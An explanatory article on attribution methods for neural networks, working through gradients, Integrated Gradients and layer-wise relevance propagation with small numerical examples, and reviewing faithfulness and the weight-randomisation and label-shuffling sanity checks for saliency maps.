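# Attribution methods for neural networks: measuring their faithfulness and their cost

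## What Integrated Gradients and relevance propagation compute, and what faithfulness means

An attribution method takes a trained machine-learning model and one input, and scores each part of that input, such as a pixel or a word, for its share in the model's output. People usually view the scores as a heatmap, also called a saliency map, which overlays them on the input as colours, often red for features that raised the output and blue for features that lowered it. The methods matter most for deep neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers that nobody can read directly. Engineers use heatmaps to look for faults in such networks. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

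Dozens of attribution methods exist, and they often disagree. *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a bird next to heatmaps from nine popular methods, which differ widely in the pixels they mark. Two of the most used methods are Integrated Gradients, which three researchers at Google published in 2017, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which a group based mostly in Berlin published in 2015. Both are easiest to understand by starting with a simpler quantity, the gradient.

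### Scores, gradients and passes

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of pixel intensities x = (x₁, …, x_d), passes it through several layers of simple units, and outputs one score per class, such as "cat" or "dog". The class with the highest score is the prediction. An attribution concerns one of these scores, f(x), usually that of the predicted or the correct class. It is a list a = (a₁, …, a_d) with one attribution score for each input feature.

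Each unit in the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function to the result. The most common such function is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

A forward pass computes f(x) from x, layer by layer. A backward pass runs through the layers in reverse and computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which f would change if each feature changed a little. It uses the chain rule, multiplying the weights and the slopes of the nonlinear functions along the way back. Since the backward pass needs values from the forward pass, computing one gradient takes one pass of each kind, however many pixels the image has. Counting passes is therefore a convenient way to measure computation independently of the hardware. Another way to get an attribution is to cover one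 pixel at a time and record how the score changes, which takes more than 50,000 forward passes for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

### The plain gradient and saturation

The attribution that takes the least compute is the gradient itself. It describes the effect of a small change in each feature, but even in a linear model it doesn't show how much each feature contributed to the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two investments. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are the amounts invested, and the capital after ten years is C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra euro adds far more to the capital in the second investment. But if someone put 100,000 euros into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributed 105,000 to the final capital and the second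 only 10,000. The method called gradient × input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the feature's value, which gives these contributions, at least in a linear model.

In a network with nonlinear units both can fail completely. The standard example comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the paper that introduced Integrated Gradients. It is a network with one input and one ReLU:

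f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The function f rises with slope 1 until it reaches the value 1 at x = 1, and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient × input is 2·0 = 0. But the output rises from f(0) = 0 to f(2) = 1, and x is the only feature, so x must have caused the increase.

This is called saturation: the feature has already had its full effect, so slightly increasing it changes nothing. Smooth functions can behave in much the same way. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) use the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but has a gradient of only 0.034 at x = 1. Similarly, when a classifier assigns a very high probability to its answer, the gradient can be small for the same pixels that made the probability high.

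### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by looking at the gradient along the whole way to the input. The user first picks a baseline x′, a reference input meant to contain no information, such as a black image. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient over that line, and multiplies the average for each feature by the distance that feature travelled:

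IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, so its average is 1/2. The input is 2 away from the baseline, so the attribution is 2 · 1/2 = 1, which equals the increase in f.

That agreement holds in general. Along the path, the rate at which f changes is the sum over all features of gradient times speed, and integrating this rate gives the total change in f. The attributions therefore add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. This puts them in the same units as f, so an attribution of 0.3 means that the method assigns 0.3 units of the change in f to that feature.

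Sundararajan and colleagues arrived at the formula by writing down axioms, properties that any attribution ought to have, and looking for a method that satisfied them. They did not rely on comparing heatmaps because, when one looked odd, they could not tell whether the method or the model was the cause.

One axiom, sensitivity, requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. The plain gradient breaks this axiom in the example above. Completeness guarantees sensitivity, because the one feature that changed must receive the whole difference in output. A companion axiom requires a score of zero for any feature the function does not depend on.

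Another axiom, implementation invariance, requires two networks that compute the same function to receive the same attributions, even if their internal wiring differs. Integrated Gradients satisfies this axiom because a gradient depends only on the function.

These axioms do not determine the path. A curved path from baseline to input also gives a complete attribution, and methods that attribute along any such path, straight or curved, are called path methods. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only path that always gives two interchangeable features equal attributions when they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline.

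The baseline is also a free choice, and it can change the scores. Sarpong and Commey show this with f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature a score of ½. From the baseline (1, 0), it gives 0 and 1, since only the second feature changes. Both pairs of scores sum to 1, the difference in output between the input and the baseline, and each pair is correct for its baseline. When the baseline is a black image, a pixel that is black in the input gets a score of 0 because its value does not change, however much the classifier relies on its being black.

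### The number of steps

A computer cannot evaluate the integral exactly for a real network, so it averages the gradients at m evenly spaced points. Each point, or step, requires one forward and one backward pass. In the one-ReLU example, three steps that start at the baseline (left endpoints) fall at x = 0, 2/3 and 4/3. The gradient is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the third, which gives an overestimate of 2 · 2/3 = 1.33. The formula that Sundararajan and colleagues print leaves out the baseline and includes the input (right endpoints), and it underestimates by the same amount.

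| Steps | Left endpoints | Right endpoints | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 51 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 1 |

For an odd number of steps m, the error here is 1/m, so 21 steps bring it below 5 percent. For real networks, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300 steps to keep the error within 5 percent. They also advise developers to compare the sum of the scores with f(x) − f(x′) and to raise m if the two are too far apart, which takes at most two more forward passes. This check also catches algebra mistakes. In *Integrated Decision Gradients*, Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023) work the same one-ReLU example and give the attribution as 2. This must be wrong because the function rose by only 1, since its slope is 1 on only half of the path.

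Strongly nonlinear networks need more steps. Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation model. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested nine step counts between 100 and 1,500 on language models and chose 500 for Falcon, Llama and Mistral, and 1,000 for Qwen, which converged more slowly. In *XU-RS* (2026), a calculation on a language model used 128 baselines, with 512 gradients for each of 123 baselines and 2,048 for each of the other five, for a total of 73,216 gradients before any diagnostic runs.

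Such numbers may arise partly because the score is flat along most of the path. Walker and colleagues plot an image classifier's class score along the path for one image, and it climbs from 0 to 7.2 within the first fifth. With evenly spaced steps, four out of five gradients are then computed where the score barely changes. They add that these late gradients are noisy and spoil the heatmap, and they propose weighting each gradient by how fast the score is changing at that point. The late gradients in the one-ReLU example are exactly zero and add nothing to the attributions, but in a deep network, small changes that cancel in the total can still affect the attributions of individual pixels.

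### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, describe a method that passes the output f(x) back through the network as a quantity called relevance. Each unit distributes its relevance among the units that fed it, until all of it has reached the input. The guiding principle is conservation, meaning that the relevances in every layer should sum to f(x). Unlike Integrated Gradients, the method uses no path and no explicit baseline.

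Conservation alone does not determine how to divide a unit's relevance among its inputs, as Bach and colleagues point out. One could divide it in proportion to the absolute size of each input's contribution. For f = 3x₁ − x₂ at (1, 1), where the output is 2, that rule gives x₁ a relevance of 1.5 and x₂ a relevance of 0.5. These sum to the output, but x₂ gets positive relevance even though it lowered the output.

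The usual rule divides relevance in proportion to signed contributions. Let zᵢⱼ = xᵢ·wᵢⱼ be what unit i adds to the weighted sum of unit j in the next layer, and let zⱼ be that whole sum, including the bias. Unit i then receives the fraction zᵢⱼ/zⱼ of unit j's relevance. When zⱼ is close to zero this fraction can become enormous, so the epsilon rule adds a small constant ε to the denominator, with the same sign as zⱼ:

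Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

A small network shows the procedure. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

at the input (1, 2). In the forward pass the first hidden unit computes ReLU(3) = 3 and the second computes ReLU(−1) = 0, so the output is 2·3 + 0 = 6. Going back, with ε negligible, the output's relevance of 6 goes entirely to the first hidden unit, because the second contributed nothing. The first unit's sum of 3 consisted of 1 from x₁ and 2 from x₂. Hence x₁ receives a third of the relevance, which is 2, and x₂ receives two thirds, which is 4.

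The constant ε absorbs some of the relevance at every layer. With ε = 0.1, the scores in this example become 1.90 and 3.81, which add up to about 0.29 less than the original 6.

One backward pass is enough for all of this, for a reason that Ancona and colleagues made explicit. Write the relevance of each unit as its output times some coefficient, Rⱼ = xⱼ·cⱼ, where xⱼ = g(zⱼ) and g is the unit's nonlinear function. Putting this into the rule, without ε, gives

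cᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · (g(zⱼ)/zⱼ) · cⱼ

An ordinary backward pass computes the same expression, but with the slope g′(zⱼ) in place of the ratio g(zⱼ)/zⱼ. We can therefore replace the slope of every nonlinear function with the ratio of its output to its input, run the backward pass as usual, and multiply the result by the input. This takes one forward and one backward pass and doesn't require choosing a number of steps.

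For a ReLU, the ratio and the slope are both 1 when the unit is active and both 0 when it is not, so the epsilon rule (with ε negligible) equals gradient × input in a network whose only nonlinear functions are ReLUs. In the example, the gradient at (1, 2) is (2, 2), and multiplying it by the input gives 2 and 4 again. The epsilon rule also has the same weakness as the gradient. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, it assigns all the relevance, which is 1, to the bias and 0 to x.

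The two methods give different results with other nonlinear functions. Because tanh passes through the origin, its ratio of output to input is the average slope between 0 and z, which stays bounded. The sigmoid equals ½ at zero, so its ratio grows without limit as z approaches zero. Ancona and colleagues found that with sigmoids the epsilon rule concentrated its scores on a few features and gave no meaningful attributions.

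Sarpong and Commey restrict the equivalence to networks without biases, whereas *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) had already proved it for piecewise linear units with biases. They disagree because the equivalence depends on whether the denominator includes the bias. If the first hidden unit of the example has a bias of 1, its sum is 4 and the output is 8. When the denominator includes the bias, x₁ gets 8·¼ = 2 and x₂ gets 8·½ = 4. These scores still equal gradient × input, but they add up to 6 instead of 8 because the remaining 2 goes to the bias. When the denominator leaves the bias out, the scores are 2.67 and 5.33, which add up to 8 but no longer equal gradient × input.

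The same choice affects an objection by Sundararajan and colleagues, repeated in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), that relevance propagation violates implementation invariance. For ReLU networks, the objection applies only if the biases are left out of the denominators. For example, the networks ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)) compute the same function and give 1 at the input (3, 1). Without the biases in the denominators, relevance propagation assigns 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network and 2 and −1 in the second. With the biases, it assigns 3 and −1 in both, but these sum to 2 while the output is 1, so relevance is no longer conserved.

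In practice, people often use other rules, such as the gamma rule, which gives extra weight to positive contributions. Many implementations also apply different rules to different layers. With these changes, relevance propagation is no longer equivalent to gradient × input. Newer rules cover the attention layers of language models. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) notes that relevance propagation still takes a single backward pass, but that it needs values from the forward pass that standard software does not always keep. For example, the gradient of an addition is 1 whatever the two inputs were, so the software discards the inputs, and relevance propagation has to recover them from elsewhere in the network.

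| Attribution for one output | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, or gradient × input | 1 | 1 |
| Relevance propagation | 1 | 1, modified |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 50 | 50 |
| Integrated Gradients, 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Removing one pixel at a time, 224 × 224 image | 50,177 | 0 |

These counts measure the amount of computation, which is only loosely related to running time. A graphics processor can compute many steps of Integrated Gradients at once, since no step depends on another's result.

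### Faithfulness and plausibility

None of this establishes whether a heatmap is good, which can mean at least two things. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for keeping plausibility and faithfulness separate. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model did to reach its output. For the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow, a heatmap highlighting the snow is faithful but looks like a mistake, while one highlighting the animal's face looks sensible but is wrong about the model.

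Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the worst kind of explanation may be one that is plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An unfaithful explanation that was also implausible would at least make the judge wary.

Asking people to rate heatmaps measures plausibility, because the raters don't know how the model works. Comparing heatmaps with human annotations, such as a box drawn around the object, also measures plausibility, because the box records where a person thinks the evidence is. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which Integrated Gradients also marks the leaf. The leaf lies outside any box around the butterfly, but the network may well have used it.

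Even if an explanation improves people's work, it may not be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights look reasonable, and they would make better decisions without learning anything about which words the model had used. I see no counterargument when the question is faithfulness, though the system would pass a test of whether it helps users.

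### Why there is usually no correct answer to compare with

Attributions for a deep network usually can't be checked against true scores, because there are none. Wang and colleagues explain that an image with d pixels has d unknown scores but only one equation to determine them, which requires the scores to add up to the model's output. Infinitely many lists of scores satisfy that equation.

Attributions can remain ambiguous even when the baseline is fixed. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f = min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients assigns the entire output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path. Another method from economics switches the features on one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each feature's effect. It assigns ½ to each, because switching on either feature alone leaves the output at 0. Both attributions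 are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is somewhat subjective.

Researchers can sometimes test an attribution method against a feature the model is known to use. They plant a shortcut in the training data, such as a word that always appears with one label, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and check whether the method ranks that word near the top. Sarpong and Commey count this among the evaluations that offer a controlled truth about the model. However, the test works only for the planted feature, and results from artificial data need careful interpretation. *XU-RS* reports that its original synthetic dataset could be used to check the attribution calculations but not to establish that the method reliably recovers meaningful evidence.

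Completeness tests the numerical integration, so it can't substitute for the missing answer, even though it compares the scores with something the model computed. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the completeness error of Integrated Gradients with m steps equals the error in approximating the path integral. With the exact integral, the error is zero for every model and every baseline, including a badly chosen one.

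Checking the sum can miss errors in the individual scores. For example, subtracting one copy of the saturating function from another gives f = [1 − ReLU(1 − x₁)] − [1 − ReLU(1 − x₂)]. With baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 2), the exact scores are 1 and −1, but three left-endpoint steps give 1.33 and −1.33. Each score is off by a third, but the sum is still 0, the correct total. It is safer to also recompute the individual scores with more steps, as *Chemical Substructure Representations for Hierarchical Learning in Metal-Organic Frameworks* (2026) does for networks that predict properties of porous crystals. For one of these networks, doubling the steps from 256 to 512 raised the share of attributions that sum correctly to within 5 percent from 96.4 to 99.2 percent.

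A method can also be complete but useless as an explanation. For example, a method that always assigns the whole difference f(x) − f(x′) to the top left pixel satisfies completeness on every image, without computing any gradients. Integrated Gradients is far more sensible, but a completeness check can't distinguish the two methods. Later theorems make precise how little a complete attribution is guaranteed to reveal about a model's behaviour.

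Tests of faithfulness therefore have to be indirect, and each relies on an assumption about how a faithful explanation would behave. Jacovi and Goldberg find three such assumptions in the literature. The first is that models which make the same predictions reason in the same way, and so should receive the same explanations. The second is that similar inputs with similar outputs should receive similar explanations. The third is that parts of the input matter independently of one another, which underlies tests that erase the highest-scoring words or pixels and check whether the prediction changes. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse the third assumption, and even the product x₁·x₂ violates it.

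They also expect every method to fail in some cases, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must lose information. A single counterexample therefore proves little about a method's usefulness in practice. They ask instead for measures of how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. A method might be faithful enough when the task is judging the sentiment of film reviews, but not when it is answering questions.

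## The weight-randomisation test: heatmaps that ignore the model

Researchers can test an attribution method without knowing the correct scores by damaging the model and checking whether the heatmap changes. A network's weights hold everything it learned in training, so replacing them with random numbers makes its predictions worthless. If the heatmap still looks the same, it probably never depended on what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), and some widely used methods failed them.

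### Randomising the weights layer by layer

Adebayo and colleagues first gave the layer closest to the output new random weights, recomputed the heatmap for the same image and compared it with the original. Then they randomised the next layer down as well, and continued until no trained weights remained. They call this cascading randomisation. In another version, they randomised a single layer and kept the trained weights in the others, to find out which layers a heatmap depends on.

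The largest network in the main experiments was Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Its weights were randomised in 17 blocks. The experiments also used small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (items of clothing).

They measured the similarity of two heatmaps in four ways. Two use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how the heatmaps rank the pixels and is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. One of these keeps the signs of the scores, while the other takes absolute values first and so treats strong evidence for and against a class alike. The third measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches, and the fourth compares the directions of edges. To see what values unrelated heatmaps get, they compared random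 noise with the gradient heatmaps of 50 images, and all four averages were within 0.002 of zero.

The test needs no retraining, but it multiplies the computation needed for attribution. With 17 blocks, one image requires 18 heatmaps, which take 18 forward and 18 backward passes for the plain gradient, and 900 of each for Integrated Gradients with 50 steps.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM both changed substantially and passed. Grad-CAM weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their gradients to produce a coarse heatmap. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also counts SmoothGrad as passing. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and under randomisation its heatmap becomes a noisy drawing of edges rather than complete noise.

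Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back, which gives much cleaner pictures. Adebayo and colleagues reported that its heatmaps did not change however many layers they randomised. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed that a bug in the original code kept these heatmaps identical even after the early layers had become random. In their own runs, the heatmaps stayed identical when only the last layer was random, so the method does fail for later layers. But the bug may explain the most striking picture in the original paper, in which a trained network and a completely random one gave virtually indistinguishable Guided Backpropagation heatmaps for a child's skeletal X-ray.

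The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient × input depended on the measure. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised. The correlation of absolute values also stayed high, but the correlation of signed values dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports a reply from Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, that the method passes if the comparison keeps the signs. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found the same drop on an Inception network. The reply seems right, since completeness holds only for signed scores. But many people look at heatmaps of absolute values, and they would not notice that the network had changed.

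### Shuffling the labels

In the companion test, Adebayo and colleagues randomly permuted the labels of the training images instead of randomising the weights, and trained a network until it predicted more than 95 percent of the permuted labels correctly. Since these labels are unrelated to the images, the network can only memorise them, and it does no better than chance on new images. The researchers compared its heatmaps with those of a normally trained network on the same test images. If heatmaps for CT scans stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the heatmaps could not explain how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

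Gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed considerably. Guided Backpropagation heatmaps changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. With Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, many signs changed but the shape of the digit remained. This test takes far more computation than the first because it requires training a second network. Adebayo and colleagues ran it only on the two small datasets.

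### Why edges look like an explanation

An edge detector is a fixed formula that marks sharp changes of brightness in an image. It uses no model or training data, yet its output closely resembles some heatmaps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation. In a photograph of a single object, the strongest edges often follow the object's outline, which is where people expect the evidence to be. An edge map therefore looks like a plausible explanation for the output of almost any classifier, including one with random weights.

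Heatmaps can highlight edges in an image because of the network's architecture alone. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network that slides one filter of 3 by 3 weights over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Each pixel feeds nine positions, and its gradient is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to the active ones. In an area of uniform brightness, all nine positions compute the same value, so they are all active or all inactive. Every pixel in the area then has the same gradient. At an edge, some positions are active and others are not, so with almost any filter, trained or random, the gradient differs from that in the surrounding area.

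Multiplying by the input has a similar effect. The background of an MNIST image is 0, so gradient × input gives it a score of 0 whatever the weights are. Even for a linear model f(x) = w·x, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives pixel i the score wᵢxᵢ, so random weights produce a noisy copy of the image. (Adebayo and colleagues print half this value, which would violate completeness, but the factor doesn't affect their argument.) The scores have random signs but their magnitudes follow the image, so the two versions of the rank correlation disagree.

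The choice of dataset can also make the heatmaps of trained and random networks similar. If an image contains only a digit, a trained network should highlight the digit, and a random network that responds to strokes at all will highlight it too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the similarity may come from the task rather than the method. They call the task a confounder because it determines both the test images and what the trained network learns.

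They therefore designed tasks in which only a trained network could identify the relevant part of the image. In one, they combined two photographs from different groups of ImageNet classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the photograph from the first group determined the label. A network fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77 percent accuracy. In the examples they show, its Guided Backpropagation heatmaps highlight only the espresso, while those of a random network highlight both photographs. The plain gradient behaves the same way, so both methods pass on this task.

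This weakens the case against Guided Backpropagation but doesn't eliminate it. Fine-tuning can change a network's early layers as well as its late ones, so a heatmap that depended only on the early layers could also change. Yona and Greenfeld do show that similar heatmaps on images of single objects are weak evidence against a method.

### Why some relevance rules converge

Sixt and colleagues extended the test to other methods that modify the backward pass, including several rules of layer-wise relevance propagation, and nearly all of them failed. Their explanation does not depend on randomised weights. It starts from the z⁺ rule, which passes relevance back only along positive contributions:

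Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / Σₖ(xₖwₖⱼ)⁺ · Rⱼ

The superscript ⁺ replaces negative numbers with 0. Each unit j distributes its relevance in non-negative shares that add up to 1, so each layer mixes the relevance it receives from the layer above.

A small example shows what repeated mixing does. Suppose every layer has two units. The first unit passes 70 percent of its relevance to the first unit in the layer below and 30 percent to the second. The second unit passes 40 percent to the first unit below and 60 percent to the second. The explanation for "cat" starts with all the relevance in the first unit, and the explanation for "dog" starts with all of it in the second.

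| Layers passed | "Cat" | "Dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

The gap between the two explanations is multiplied by 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 at each layer. After five layers they are almost the same, although they started as opposites. Since shares in the z⁺ rule lie between 0 and 1, this factor cannot exceed 1. If the rule allowed negative shares, the first unit could pass on 1.5 and −0.5, and the second −0.5 and 1.5. The factor would be 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2, and the gap would double at each layer.

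Sixt and colleagues proved a general version. Applying the z⁺ rule through many layers multiplies many non-negative matrices. If these matrices approach a limit, the product converges to a matrix of rank 1, which turns every vector into a multiple of one fixed vector. The theorem excludes limits with a column of zeros or with two orthogonal columns, which would correspond to two units that share no inputs. Once the product has converged, the layers above, which decide between the classes, can change only the overall scale or sign of the heatmap, and normalising the heatmap for display removes the scale.

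Sixt and colleagues computed z⁺ heatmaps of one photograph for the classes "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on VGG-16, a standard image classifier. After they scaled both heatmaps to the range from 0 to 1, the differences over all pixels added up to less than 0.0004.

To trace the convergence through a network, they replaced the relevance at a late layer with two random vectors, passed both back, and measured the cosine similarity of the results at each layer. A value of 1 means the two results point in the same direction, so only their scale still depends on the starting vector. They tested VGG-16, the deeper ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network, using 200 images with five random vectors each. All their experiments together took about a day on one machine with two graphics cards.

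The table summarises Sixt and colleagues' findings. The αβ rules multiply positive shares by α and negative shares by β, with α − β = 1. The z⁺ rule is the case α = 1, β = 0. DeepLIFT passes back differences from a reference input instead of gradients.

| Method | Converges? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| z⁺ rule, Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backpropagation | Yes | Theorem and measurement |
| αβ rule with α = 2, β = 1 | Yes | Measurement |
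| αβ rule with α = 5, β = 4 | Considerably on ResNet-50, less on VGG-16 | Measurement |
| PatternAttribution | Yes, more slowly | Measurement |
| Basic rule with signed shares | No | Equals gradient × input in ReLU networks |
| DeepLIFT | No | Positive and negative relevance influence each other |

Methods that converged reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, apart from the αβ rule with α = 5. In the six-layer network the z⁺ rule already exceeded 0.999999. When Sixt and colleagues changed DeepLIFT so that positive and negative relevance no longer mixed, it converged too, which supports their explanation. Guided Backpropagation fails for a different reason. Its extra ReLU makes the backward pass nonlinear, so the theorem does not apply.

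Combining rules helps only partly. A common combination uses the signed rule in the final dense layers and an αβ rule in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, randomising the weights changes the resulting heatmaps, but mainly by making whole regions stronger or weaker. The fine detail within each region stays the same because the αβ layers still converge.

The class comparison and the cosine measurement do not randomise any weights, so objections to weight randomisation do not apply to them. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) accepts that these heatmaps barely react to random weights, but proposes reading them as the input information that the network used, rather than as scores. It also points out that such methods have helped to detect spurious correlations. They may be useful for this, but a heatmap that is the same for "cat"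 and "dog" can't explain why the network chose "cat".

### Noise, skip connections and the ranking of methods

Binder and colleagues object to another use of the test, ranking methods by how much their heatmaps change. Several of them also wrote the paper that introduced relevance propagation, so they had a method to defend. They compared the randomisation test with an occlusion test, which blurs the highest-scoring patches of an image and measures how far the prediction falls. On 1,000 ImageNet images, Guided Backpropagation and several variants of relevance propagation did much better in the occlusion test than the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. In the randomisation test, Guided Backpropagation did worse than those three.

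One reason is that noise lowers the similarity of two heatmaps. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of a patch in the two heatmaps, σ_AB is their covariance, and C₂ is a small constant. Two unrelated noise patterns have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero as well. A method that ignored both the image and the network and returned fresh random numbers would therefore get a nearly perfect result. Adebayo and colleagues' own calibration against noise already implies this. Gradients of deep ReLU networks are noisy, which may be part of why the gradient scores so well.

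The other reason is that a network with random upper layers still has its trained lower layers. If these do not respond to a patch of grass, nothing above them can respond to it, and a faithful heatmap should leave the grass blank both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to remain important. Binder and colleagues proved a bound for a randomised unit fed by two groups of equal size, where every activation in the strong group is at least ten times every activation in the weak group. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the weak group's contribution exceeds it is at most about 3 percent.

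Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the network's scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original ones. The heatmap hardly changed, which was correct because the network was still computing much the same thing.

Binder and colleagues accept the principle that changing the weights should change the explanation. They want the test used only to check whether the heatmap changes, not to rank the methods that pass. They admit that the occlusion test isn't conclusive either, because it feeds the network unnatural images and its results depend on how the images are altered.

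Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test instead. Their Smooth version uses sampling to reduce the influence of noise on the result, which requires more heatmaps. Their Efficient version randomises the whole network at once and measures how much the heatmap's complexity, roughly its disorder, rises, rather than comparing heatmaps for similarity. A method that always returns noise gets no advantage from this measure, since its heatmaps are as disordered before randomisation as after. The Efficient version also needs only two heatmaps per image, where the cascade on Inception v3 needs 18. The earlier workshop paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023), reports that both versions made the test more reliable. But randomising everything at once cannot show which layers a heatmap depends on, so a method that ignores only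 the last layers could pass.

### How researchers use the test in 2025 and 2026

The original test is still common, often reported as one line in a table. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) ran a version from Quantus, a software library for evaluating explanations, and reported the average rank correlation between heatmaps from before and after randomisation. They used 100 images instead of their full 1,000 because the test takes so much computation. Integrated Gradients scored 0.016 and the plain gradient 0.075. Their own trained explainer scored 0.051, which they count as passing because it is close to zero. By Binder and colleagues' argument, the difference between 0.016 and 0.075 does not show which method is more faithful.

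Some papers conclude too much from passing this test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied cascading randomisation to an image classifier designed to produce its own heatmaps. The heatmaps from before and after randomisation had low similarity, and the paper concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model really sees. The result shows only that the regions depend on the weights.

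Other evaluations leave the test out. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* scores 11 methods on six measures, none of which involves random weights. Guided Backpropagation has the best average rank for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, although it comes last for a vision transformer. Someone choosing from the ResNet-50 results alone would pick a method whose heatmaps can stay the same when the last layer's weights are randomised. Sarpong and Commey still list failing this test as the typical fault of methods that modify the backward pass, and they give Guided Backpropagation as their example.

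### What a failure and a pass prove

If two networks rely on different pixels and a method gives both the same heatmap, that heatmap can be faithful to at most one of them. A faithful method must therefore depend on the weights.

A failure is convincing when the randomised network gives clearly different outputs, the comparison keeps the signs, and the heatmaps for varied images still barely change. Such heatmaps cannot explain what the randomised layers contributed. They may still show which patterns the early layers respond to, and Sixt and colleagues think this can be enough in some applications, such as brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, where local, low-level features already predict the disease. Moderate similarity is much weaker evidence, since it can come from absolute values, from images with a single object, or from parts of the network that still work as before.

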